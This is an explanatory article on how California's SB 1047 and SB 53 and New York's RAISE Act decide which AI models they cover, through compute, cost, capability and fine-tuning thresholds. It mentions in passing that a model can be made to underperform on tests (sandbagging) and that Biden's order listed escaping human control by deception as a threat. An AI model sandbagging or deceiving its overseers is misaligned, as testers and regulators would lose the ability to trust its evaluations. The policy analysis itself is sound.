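# Compute, cost and capability triggers in California and New York frontier AI bills

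## How a law can decide which AI models it covers

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California and New York wrote safety rules for developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California later enacted SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each bill contains a trigger, the condition that decides which models or companies its duties apply to. All three triggers use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Drafters mostly changed their minds about what to combine with this threshold: a sum of money, a comparison with other models' abilities, a rule for models trained on a stronger model's outputs, or the developer's revenue.

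### Training compute and how to estimate it

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. This work is almost all multiplying and adding, and each arithmetic step is one operation. The usual kind is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

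The bills count the total operations used to train a model, not how many operations a computer performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Even good accounts of SB 1047 confuse the total with a speed. An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), and Covington lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech both gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second".

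To estimate the total, multiply four things: the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and the time in seconds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the case of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Running flat out for a week, it gets through 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose a developer has 100,000 of them and achieves 40% of peak speed:

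100,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.4 × 8 million seconds ≈ 10^26 operations

Eight million seconds is about 93 days. With chips three times as fast the same developer would be done in a month.

There is less agreement on which compute belongs in the total. Developers first do one very large training run, called pre-training, and then improve the model with further training, called fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and anyone who adapted a model would otherwise have to measure its compute again. In the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, fine-tuning took about 14% as much. The European Union's AI Act instead adds up everything done to enhance a model before release. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist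 Sara Hooker raises harder cases, such as whether to count every part of a model built from several specialised parts when only a few work on any one question. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little while the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. The arithmetic supports this for fine-tuning, since at that pace a 14% difference equals about five weeks of growth. But cheap improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and a compute total does not reflect that gain.

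### Four kinds of trigger

Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, because it has to reserve the chips and the money. A law with a compute trigger can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft during training. Companies that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data, though this helps less when the developer owns its data centres.

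A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. If that holds for three years, a developer could match an old 10^26 model with about 6 × 10^24 operations and stay well under the threshold. Meanwhile, growing budgets and cheaper chips push more models over it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Heim and Koessler find reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it, and do not think the right direction is obvious.

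**Training cost.** This is the price in dollars of the compute used for training, so a developer can estimate it in advance once it knows what compute costs. SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, would have had developers use average cloud prices at the start of training, according to Inside Global Tech. An outside checker needs the operation count and a record of those prices. A cost threshold spares small companies, but a fixed sum buys more compute over time. Heim and Koessler cite a figure that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so the same sum buys about twice as many operations two years later. A threshold set at the initial cost of 10^26 operations would soon correspond to more operations than that, and the law would no longer cover models trained with only slightly more than 10^26.

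**Measured capability.** Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a capability trigger is the only one of the four that tests for it. It is also the hardest to apply. Testers can examine a model only during or after training. Rewording a question slightly changes the results, and failing to find an ability does not prove the model lacks it. A company can pick flattering tests or have the model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Outsiders need access to the model and the skill to test it, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler thought neither regulators nor independent testers were ready.

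A drafter can base coverage on how capable a developer expects a model to be, so that it can be decided before the model is tested, but forecasters disagree widely about capabilities. An advantage of a capability standard is that it still covers equally capable models when training gets cheaper. Individual tests become outdated and need replacing, but the ability that worried the legislature stays the same.

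A law can select models by the size of their developer, measured by revenue or number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Developers know their revenue for last year before this year's training begins, and auditors already examine it. Over time, inflation and growth push more companies past a fixed revenue threshold. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A start-up funded by investors could train a dangerous model and fall outside the law, and the law would cover a supermarket chain unless it also included a test of the model.

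### The executive order of 2023 and the number 10^26

Researchers proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations before any government adopted it. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* gave it as an example of a simple rule for identifying models that might have dangerous abilities. The paper also warned that, all else equal, a model below a fixed threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous over time.

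*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined the models of concern, "dual-use foundation models", by their capability. A model qualified if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control by deception. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to turn this definition into technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until the Secretary did so, training compute served as a substitute, and companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the finished model and the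 results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour.

The order does not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26, and Hooker complained in 2024 that no government had justified its figure. The most likely explanation is that the threshold was above the compute used for any model then on the market. It was about five times the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, by the estimate in the Institute for Law & AI's article, and the newsletter Understanding AI, in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, took the order to be aimed at models significantly more powerful than GPT-4. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the largest known run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended the threshold on the same ground, and KSL quotes him as saying that it left out models "that we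 know, based on current evidence, lack the ability to cause critical harm".

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, which by the usual estimates covered GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Crossing it creates only a presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer may try to rebut. The European Commission may also change the threshold or designate models on other grounds, including capability.

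The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule on 11 September 2024 but had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office. He rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a further order told officials to review what agencies had done under it. By then, state bills had adopted the compute threshold in Biden's order. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and use them to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The federal government has therefore moved to measured capability, but meeting the test creates no obligations.

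### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler argue for compute in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities increase the damage that misuse or failure can do. They concede that each step holds loosely and that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. So they would use it as a first filter, to pick out the models that companies must report and test, and base the precautions a developer has to take on the test results. They wouldn't start with capability tests, the better measure, because a first filter has to be cheap and available early, and the tests are neither.

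Hooker argues that the links are too weak even to show where a filter should go. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure size in parameters, and a small model trained on far more data can use a lot of compute. Her biological example is stronger. xTrimoPGLM exceeded Biden's 10^23 threshold by a factor of six without appearing any more dangerous than earlier models, and a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

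She would replace the fixed number with a threshold set each year at a given percentile of that year's models, and would add an index that combines several measures of performance. Both proposals have drawbacks that she does not dwell on. A developer could not be sure before training whether a percentile rule would cover its model, and a performance index brings back the difficulties of capability testing.

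Much of the disagreement over thresholds depends on what the law requires of developers that cross them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for light duties such as registration, where wrongly including a developer leads at worst to some unnecessary paperwork, but accepts that rules restricting a model's release would need more careful criteria. Light duties do nothing about the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold.

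Critics have pressed that error hardest since 2024, because developers can now make a model more capable after training. They use more compute for inference, the running of a finished model, so that it works longer on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how this might let a model below the threshold match models above it, up to the point where extra compute stops helping. Adding inference to the count would make coverage depend on how each customer uses the model. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after pre-training to be too small to let a model skip generations, but they wrote before developers sold models designed to use a lot of compute on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. The newest critique, *Beyond Training*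 (September 2026), surveys the existing regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that training compute is an imprecise measure but values it as a simple way to select models for closer study. The most recent defence, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025), argues that the burden is light because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This is a good argument while it remains true, but the projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 suggests that a fixed threshold will not keep the group small for long.

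### The bills in order

The passage and veto dates for SB 1047 come from Foley & Lardner and Inside Global Tech.

- **February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **21 May 2024:** The California Senate passes it. The trigger is 10^26 operations or equivalent capability.
- **June 2024:** Amendments remove equivalent capability and add a cost floor of $100 million.
- **29 August 2024:** The legislature passes the amended bill.
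- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes it.
- **June 2025:** A working group that Newsom convened publishes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, with triggers based on compute, spending and distillation.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53. It covers developers above 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million.
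- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature will amend it.
- **January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **2026:** A chapter amendment, the New York device for changing a law soon after the governor signs it, brings the RAISE Act's definitions into line with California's.
- **1 January 2027:** The RAISE Act takes effect.

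## SB 1047 as the Senate passed it: 10^26 operations or equivalent capability

The California Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 with a two-part definition of "covered model", the bill's name for a model subject to its duties. The first part was the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's executive order. The second, the equivalent-capability clause, covered a model trained with less compute if its developer could expect it to perform about as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. No other provision in the three bills went as far in basing coverage on a model's ability as well as the size of its training run.

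Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol naming the tests it would run. The developer could not start training, or later release the model, while an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use it to cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The March version let the Attorney General seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

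### The definition from February to May

Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dated 7 February, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks commonly used" to rate the best models. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Industry practice and standard-setting organisations would settle the comparison. The definition also covered a model with "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but "of otherwise similar general capability".

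The catch-all was presumably meant to keep a single bad score from taking a model out of the definition, since a model can do badly on one test by chance or because its developer wanted it to. But it referred to a "relevant threshold" on a benchmark, and the definition set no such threshold. The words "in 2024" were also loosely drafted. A bill that California passes in 2024 normally takes effect in January 2025, so on a literal reading the 10^26 threshold would have covered no model trained after the law took effect. The year made more sense as part of the standard for "similar performance", meaning similar to a 10^26 model of 2024, but the sentence did not clearly put it there.

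Amendments of 20 March dropped the catch-all and made the comparison a separate test with its own date. The test covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as, or better than, a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It measured performance by benchmarks commonly used for "the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models" (large general-purpose models) and no longer referred to standard-setting organisations. The February text had mentioned only "similar" performance, which, read strictly, left out a model that did much better.

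The words "in 2024" also remained in the 10^26 threshold, where they no longer had a use. In a footnote to its analysis for the 2 April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) explained that earlier amendments had left the words in the threshold by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The California Legislature's text of 8 April accordingly strikes them from the threshold but keeps them in the comparison clause, which would have done almost nothing without a date.

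The definition did not change again before the Senate voted. The wording of 16 April, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), matches the wording the Senate passed, which appears as deleted text in the Legislature's markup of 5 June. The bill's first two committees approved it 9–0 on 2 April and 11–0 on 23 April, according to Plural Policy (2024), which tracks state legislation.

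### The 2024 baseline

The Judiciary Committee's analysis notes a concern that 10^26 would be "insufficient before long" as algorithms improved, and describes the equivalent-capability clause as the response. The clause would keep models capable of critical harm covered as training became more efficient, without any amendment to the number.

Suppose that efficiency improves threefold a year, so that each year a developer needs a third of the operations it needed the year before for the same result. In year *t*, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations then takes

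10^26 ÷ 3^(*t* − 2024) operations.

| Year of training | Operations needed to match the 2024 baseline | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 93 days |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 31 days |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10 days |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3½ days |

Threefold is a round number for illustration, a little faster than the nine-month doubling in the Institute for Law & AI's article. At that rate, a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, about a fifth of 10^26 operations, would have come under the clause at some point between 2025 and 2026. GPT-4 itself would not have, because OpenAI trained it with older methods. The clause could therefore cover one model but not another trained with the same number of operations, depending on when and how developers trained them.

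The year in the clause produced this effect. If Wiener had removed both dates, a model trained in 2027 would have had to match a 2027 model trained with 10^26 operations. Its developer would have had roughly the same algorithms as everybody else, so matching that model would normally have taken about 10^26 operations, and the clause would have added very little to the threshold.

The falling figure also mattered to companies that rent out computing power, because operators of large clusters would have had to check a customer's identity and business purpose whenever the customer used enough compute to train a covered model. By 2027, on the same schedule, three and a half days on the example cluster would have been enough to train one. An operator who knew nothing about the customer's algorithms would have had to estimate how much compute was enough that year.

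A fixed baseline covers more developers every year. There is a good case for this if the baseline marks a level of ability that helps a novice make a weapon, because that ability is as dangerous in 2027 as in 2024, even in a cheaper model. But the 2024 baseline was only a guess at where the danger might begin. Wiener wrote to the Judiciary Committee that existing models did not have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs", and that beyond 10^26 operations it became prudent to test for such capabilities. If the danger began much higher, the clause would have covered a growing number of harmless models, so the bill needed some way to exempt them.

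### The limited duty exemption

In the February text this was the "positive safety determination". The developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was an ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. The harms were:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
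- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage;
- the same amount of damage by a model that acts on its own in ways that would be crimes for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The equivalent-capability clause covered models based on a comparison of general performance, but a model could be exempt if evidence about particular dangerous abilities showed that it could not do serious harm.

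A developer could reach that finding at two points. One was after training, when it could test the model under its safety protocol. The tests had to include a margin of safety and account for later changes by other people, such as fine-tuning the model, giving it new tools or removing its safeguards. If the developer found nothing hazardous, it could end most of its duties by filing a certificate with the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created to oversee the law.

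A developer could not test a model before training it, so it had to compare the planned model with others. The planned model qualified for the exemption if it would score lower "on all benchmarks" than a model that already had an exemption, or than one outside the definition that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". By 8 April the planned model also could not have greater general capability than the model it was compared with. The exemption, rather than the definition, now addressed the concern behind February's catch-all that one benchmark can mislead.

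Comparison with a model outside the definition would seldom have helped a developer. A model covered by the equivalent-capability clause matched the 2024 baseline almost by definition, and most models outside the law fell short of it. The comparison would mainly have helped a developer that used more than 10^26 operations but expected little general ability from the model, perhaps because it was training on narrow data.

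Comparison with an exempt model mattered much more. Suppose one company trains the most capable model so far, follows every precaution, tests it and finds nothing hazardous. Once that model is certified as exempt, another company can claim the exemption for a weaker model before training starts, without a safety protocol, by showing that its model will be less capable. A company planning a stronger model has to take the precautions and run the tests itself. This answers much of the worry about the falling compute figure. A start-up that trained a covered model with 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2027 would have needed only a comparison and a certificate, provided that somebody had already certified a stronger model as exempt. If no one could do so because models at that level were dangerous, the start-up would have had the full duties, as Wiener intended.

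The arrangement depended on developers' willingness to claim the exemption, and its terms gave them reasons to hesitate. They had to sign under penalty of perjury. "Reasonably exclude the possibility" comes close to requiring proof of a negative, which tests cannot provide, and the definition of later changes included "additional training" without limiting the amount. The requirement to score lower on "all benchmarks" was also harsh. Suppose a planned model is slightly weaker than an exempt one and has a 90% chance of scoring lower on any single benchmark. Its chance of scoring lower on all of 20 independent benchmarks is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The real chance would be higher because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, but one lucky result could still disqualify the model.

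The amendments softened some of this. From March, the bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. The text of 16 April changed the name to "limited duty exemption" and replaced "shall" with "may", so a developer could skip the determination and follow the safety rules instead. A letter of 8 May from a coalition of opponents, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), still described the bill as requiring a "positive safety determination" before training. In June Wiener lowered the standard to "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, and Assembly amendments later removed the exemption.

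### Benchmarks as a legal test

After the Judiciary Committee's vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". The committee partly agreed about the equivalent-capability clause, writing in its analysis that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asking who determines which benchmarks are commonly used. Wiener promised to make it clearer which models the bill would cover in future.

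He did not do so in the definition, which kept its wording until the Senate vote. At a hearing on 23 April, which CalMatters (2024) transcribed, he told the next committee that the agreed amendments authorised the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance. If the Division had used that power to publish a list of benchmarks, it would have answered the committee's question, and an office that did not yet exist would have decided much of the law's scope. A list in the statute would have been more certain, but the legislature would have had to replace it whenever the field moved to new tests.

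With no list of benchmarks to follow, each developer would have chosen its own, mostly out of public view. A company claiming the exemption would have had to certify its reasons, but one that decided its model fell outside the definition would have had nothing to file. A wrong or self-serving decision of that kind would have come to light only if an employee or the Attorney General challenged it.

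In the Judiciary Committee's analysis, a coalition of industry associations led by CalChamber argued more broadly that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, that its thresholds would be out of date within a year, and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. An opponent can fairly raise both of the first two objections, but fixing one makes the other worse. A bare count of operations is certain but goes out of date, and the equivalent-capability clause made the definition less certain so that the law would last longer. The point about small models is harder to answer, because nothing in the definition covered a weak general model that somebody had built to do harm.

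Much depends on whether a developer can forecast a model's performance before training it. Wiener's explanation to the committee offers the best defence. The average performance of models is "predictably related" to training compute, he wrote, though performance on any single task is less so. The clause used benchmarks of general performance, which is the more predictable of these. (The exemption, with its rule about "all benchmarks", relied on the less predictable one.)

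His defence has a gap, though. The relation between compute and performance is regular only for a given training method, and the clause mattered only when the method had changed. A developer with a new algorithm can still train a series of small models with it and extrapolate to the full size, as large companies do before expensive runs. That forecast is usable well above or below the threshold but much less helpful near it. There, a developer would have had to either accept duties that might not apply or risk possibly undeserved penalties.

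The benchmark for equivalent capability was also uncertain. Developers would have had to judge whether a model would perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but no known training run had reached that size when the Senate voted. They would have been comparing a forecast for their own model with a forecast for a model that might never be built. The clause also didn't specify how efficiently the developer of that model had used its compute, and a more efficient run would have set a higher standard. The Senate could have removed most of this doubt by adding a few words to define the benchmark as the best result that 2024 methods could produce with 10^26 operations.

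The clause was also hard to apply to distilled models, which use little compute and get much of their ability from a teacher model. From March, the test was whether the *quantity of compute* was large enough to expect strong performance. A regulator could have argued that a reasonable forecast takes the teacher into account, but a developer could easily have replied that the wording referred only to the quantity of compute.

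Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once most good models answer nearly every question correctly, the test is saturated and no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. The clause would then have covered too many models, since a modest model scoring 95% would appear "similar" to a much better one with the same score. Contamination has a similar effect, because a model can score well if the test questions and answers were in its training data. The phrase "commonly used" gave some protection, because researchers replace spoiled tests with harder ones, and the legal standard would have followed them. But the baseline stayed fixed at 2024 performance. Applying it with a test written in 2027 would have required running a 2024 model on that test, and companies withdraw old models.

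Low benchmark scores could have helped a developer stay outside the law or claim an exemption, but companies use high scores to sell their models, which reduced the threat of sandbagging. A developer that advertised its model as a match for the best models of 2024 could hardly have told the Attorney General that it had not expected that performance.

Even a perfect benchmark of general performance would have been a poor measure of how dangerous some models were. A model can be excellent at mathematics, translation and legal reasoning and still be no help to someone making a nerve agent. The clause only called for a closer look at such a model, and the exemption could then release it. SB 1047 had no similar remedy for a specialised biology model that might do poorly on every general benchmark and still help with a weapon. Its definition had nothing like the lower threshold for biological models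 in Biden's order.

Supporters also understated how far the clause could reach. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign site, described the bill as covering 10^26 models "and other models with similar capabilities", and said these would cost over $100 million to train. That fairly described the 10^26 threshold but not the clause. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, then on the threefold schedule a model with the same ability would cost less than $4 million to train in 2027, even if computing became no cheaper, and many start-ups can raise that much. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that Wiener amended the bill two weeks after the Senate vote to meet industry concerns. The amendment replaced the clause with a $100 million cost condition for coverage.

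## SB 1047 after June 2024: a $100 million floor replaces equivalent capability

Wiener rewrote the trigger on 5 June 2024. The California Legislature's text of that date replaces both parts of the old definition, and defines a covered model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, where "the cost of that quantity of computing power would exceed one hundred million dollars". Developers had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost from average cloud prices. From January 2026, the $100 million would rise every year with California's consumer price index.

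### From "or" to "and"

The Senate's definition covered a model that met either the operation count or a test of expected performance, so the performance test could only add models to those covered by the count. The new definition required a model to meet both the count and a $100 million cost floor, so the floor could only remove models.

The Senate's bill would have covered the 2027 model from the earlier example, which was trained with 3.7 × 10^24 operations and was as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26. The June text would not have covered it, because the model used about 1/27 of the required operations and its compute would have cost a few million dollars. Better algorithms would have brought more models under the Senate's version each year, while under the June text, models covered at first would have dropped out as computing got cheaper.

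At a public meeting shortly before the amendment, Wiener said "We're not looking to cover startups" and that he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report of the event. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the same audience that the bill was aimed at "an extraordinarily small number of companies". MultiState reports that the change followed from critics' worries that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations and that the equivalent-capability clause would in time catch smaller models. The amendment addressed the first worry by adding the $100 million floor and the second by deleting the clause.

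The new trigger was much easier to apply because developers needed an operation count and a set of prices, rather than a forecast of how an untrained model would score on benchmarks. Cloud companies could now more or less tell from a customer's bill whether it was using enough computing to train a covered model, without guessing at the customer's algorithms.

### What $100 million buys

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is roughly what a chip three times as fast as the A100 achieves at 40% of its peak. In an hour it performs

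4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations,

so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. These cost exactly $100 million when the price is about $1.44 per chip-hour. At any higher price, every model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million and the floor has no effect. At a lower price the floor decides everything, and the effective threshold is 1.44 × 10^26 operations divided by the price in dollars.

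| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose partners opposed the bill, asked one of them in the interview *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha* whether a dollar amount makes the compute threshold obsolete. On these figures, it does only when a chip-hour costs less than $1.44.

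Wiener could have kept the equivalent-capability clause alongside the $100 million floor, but it would have made little difference, because the floor alone ended the coverage of cheap but capable models. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million only if a chip-hour costs more than $1.44. At or below that price, the clause would have added no models, and at $2 it would have added those trained with between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

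The bill referred to "average market prices of cloud compute" but did not settle whether a developer should use the price of the chips it trained on or an average over all kinds, or whether to count the discounts that large customers get. An A100 working at 40% of its peak needs about 220 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations. If A100s rented for $1 an hour and the faster chips for $2, the same computation would cost $220 million on A100s and $139 million on the faster chips. For a training run near the $100 million threshold, the choice of price could decide whether the bill applied. It also affected the fines, because the June text based the maximum penalty on the same market value instead of the model's development cost, which gave developers a second reason to estimate low.

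The June text valued the compute "at the time of training", which was ambiguous because training can last several months while prices change. Two weeks later the wording became "at the start of training".

The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from a coalition of opponents, argued that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state and that regulators would want to go through companies' finances to check it. The use of market prices partly answers this objection. What a company paid for its own data centre did not matter, so the state would have needed its computing records more than its accounts. The letter was right that the floor would treat competitors unequally. If a chip-hour costs $1.50 in January and $1.30 in July, a run of 10^26 operations costs $104 million if it starts in January and $90 million if it starts in July.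 The company that starts in January has duties for as long as it offers the model, while a rival that starts the same run in July has none.

Indexing the floor to inflation had a small effect in the same direction. The table below assumes that the price of a given amount of computing halves every 2.1 years, the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, from $2 per chip-hour in 2024, and that consumer prices rise 3% a year.

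| Year | Price of the same chip-hour | Floor after indexing | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.00 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| 2026 | $1.03 | $103 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $0.53 | $109 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $0.28 | $116 million | 6.0 × 10^26 |

Without indexing, the 2030 figure would be 5.2 × 10^26, so nearly all of the rise comes from cheaper computing. Indexing the floor to chip prices would have kept it level with 10^26 operations, but that would have made it redundant. A dollar floor therefore makes sense only if drafters want the threshold to rise over time or expect to change it later.

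### The exemption without its benchmarks

After the June amendment, a developer claiming the limited duty exemption before training still had to expect its model to score lower than the comparison model on "all benchmarks relevant under subdivision (f)". But subdivision (f), the definition of a covered model, no longer contained any benchmarks. Read literally, every model would have met this condition because there were no benchmarks to fail, leaving only the separate comparison of general capability. A court could as easily have decided that no model could meet the condition without benchmarks. The bill required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on benchmarks for the exemption by July 2026, which might have filled the gap.

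In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption and gave two reasons. The first came from CalChamber, which called the exemption a catch-22 because developers had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train it until they had decided whether it did. This was an unfair reading of the bill, because the early decision had been optional since April.

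The committee reasoned that the bill assumed advanced models were "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so exempting some of them made little sense. Wiener had made a milder claim to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, that it became prudent to test for hazardous capabilities beyond 10^26 operations. If the threshold is only a reason to test, a developer whose model passes should be able to get an exemption.

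Under the committee's version, every developer above both the compute and cost thresholds had to set up a safety protocol. Before using or releasing a covered model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, a term that covered much the same disasters as the old definition of hazardous capability. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Test results now affected what a developer could do with a covered model, but not whether the bill covered it.

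The two June changes partly offset each other. Wiener's $100 million floor removed some developers from the bill's coverage, while the committee's amendment imposed full duties on the rest, even if their models turned out to be harmless.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot stop other people from training the model further and making it dangerous. The bill had to specify when the person who did so, instead of the original developer, became responsible. Wiener and the committee changed this rule three times in just over two months.

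| Date | Fine-tuning that made the model someone else's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | None: only an "entirely independently trained" model counted as new |
| 5 June | More than 25% of the compute used to train the original |
| 18 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |

Under the 25% rule, the original developer remained responsible for the consequences of smaller changes because it had done most of the work, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom MultiState quotes. Fine-tuners could not calculate 25% of the original training compute without knowing that figure, which developers often keep secret. The June text therefore required a developer whose model others could fine-tune to give them enough information to tell when they had passed the threshold.

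A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations removed that need. It also meant that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner after less fine-tuning compute for almost every covered model, since 25% of the original compute is more than 3 × 10^25 whenever the original took over 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the threshold fell from 25% of the original compute to 3%.

The committee doubted its own number, which would make the original developer answerable for other people's fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original training. It made a rough comparison using leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, which say that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes). According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in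 65 million of the original training. The comparison is loose, because changing how a model behaves is much easier than giving it a new dangerous ability. It does apply to safeguards, because if a model already has a dangerous ability and has only learned to refuse to use it, a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring the ability out. The committee left the number in place and expected regulators to correct it later.

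*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained the last change. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would never count as its developer, and no agency could alter that. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the new floor would have had no effect until the price fell below 48 cents per chip-hour. The floor mainly protected fine-tuners by limiting how far an agency could lower the compute threshold, which at $2 per chip-hour was to 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

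Calvin also addressed open models that several parties had fine-tuned in turn. A person took on duties only by doing the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves, however much others had done before. Calvin relied on ordinary common-law rules to stop any attempt by companies to split a large run between them to stay under the threshold.

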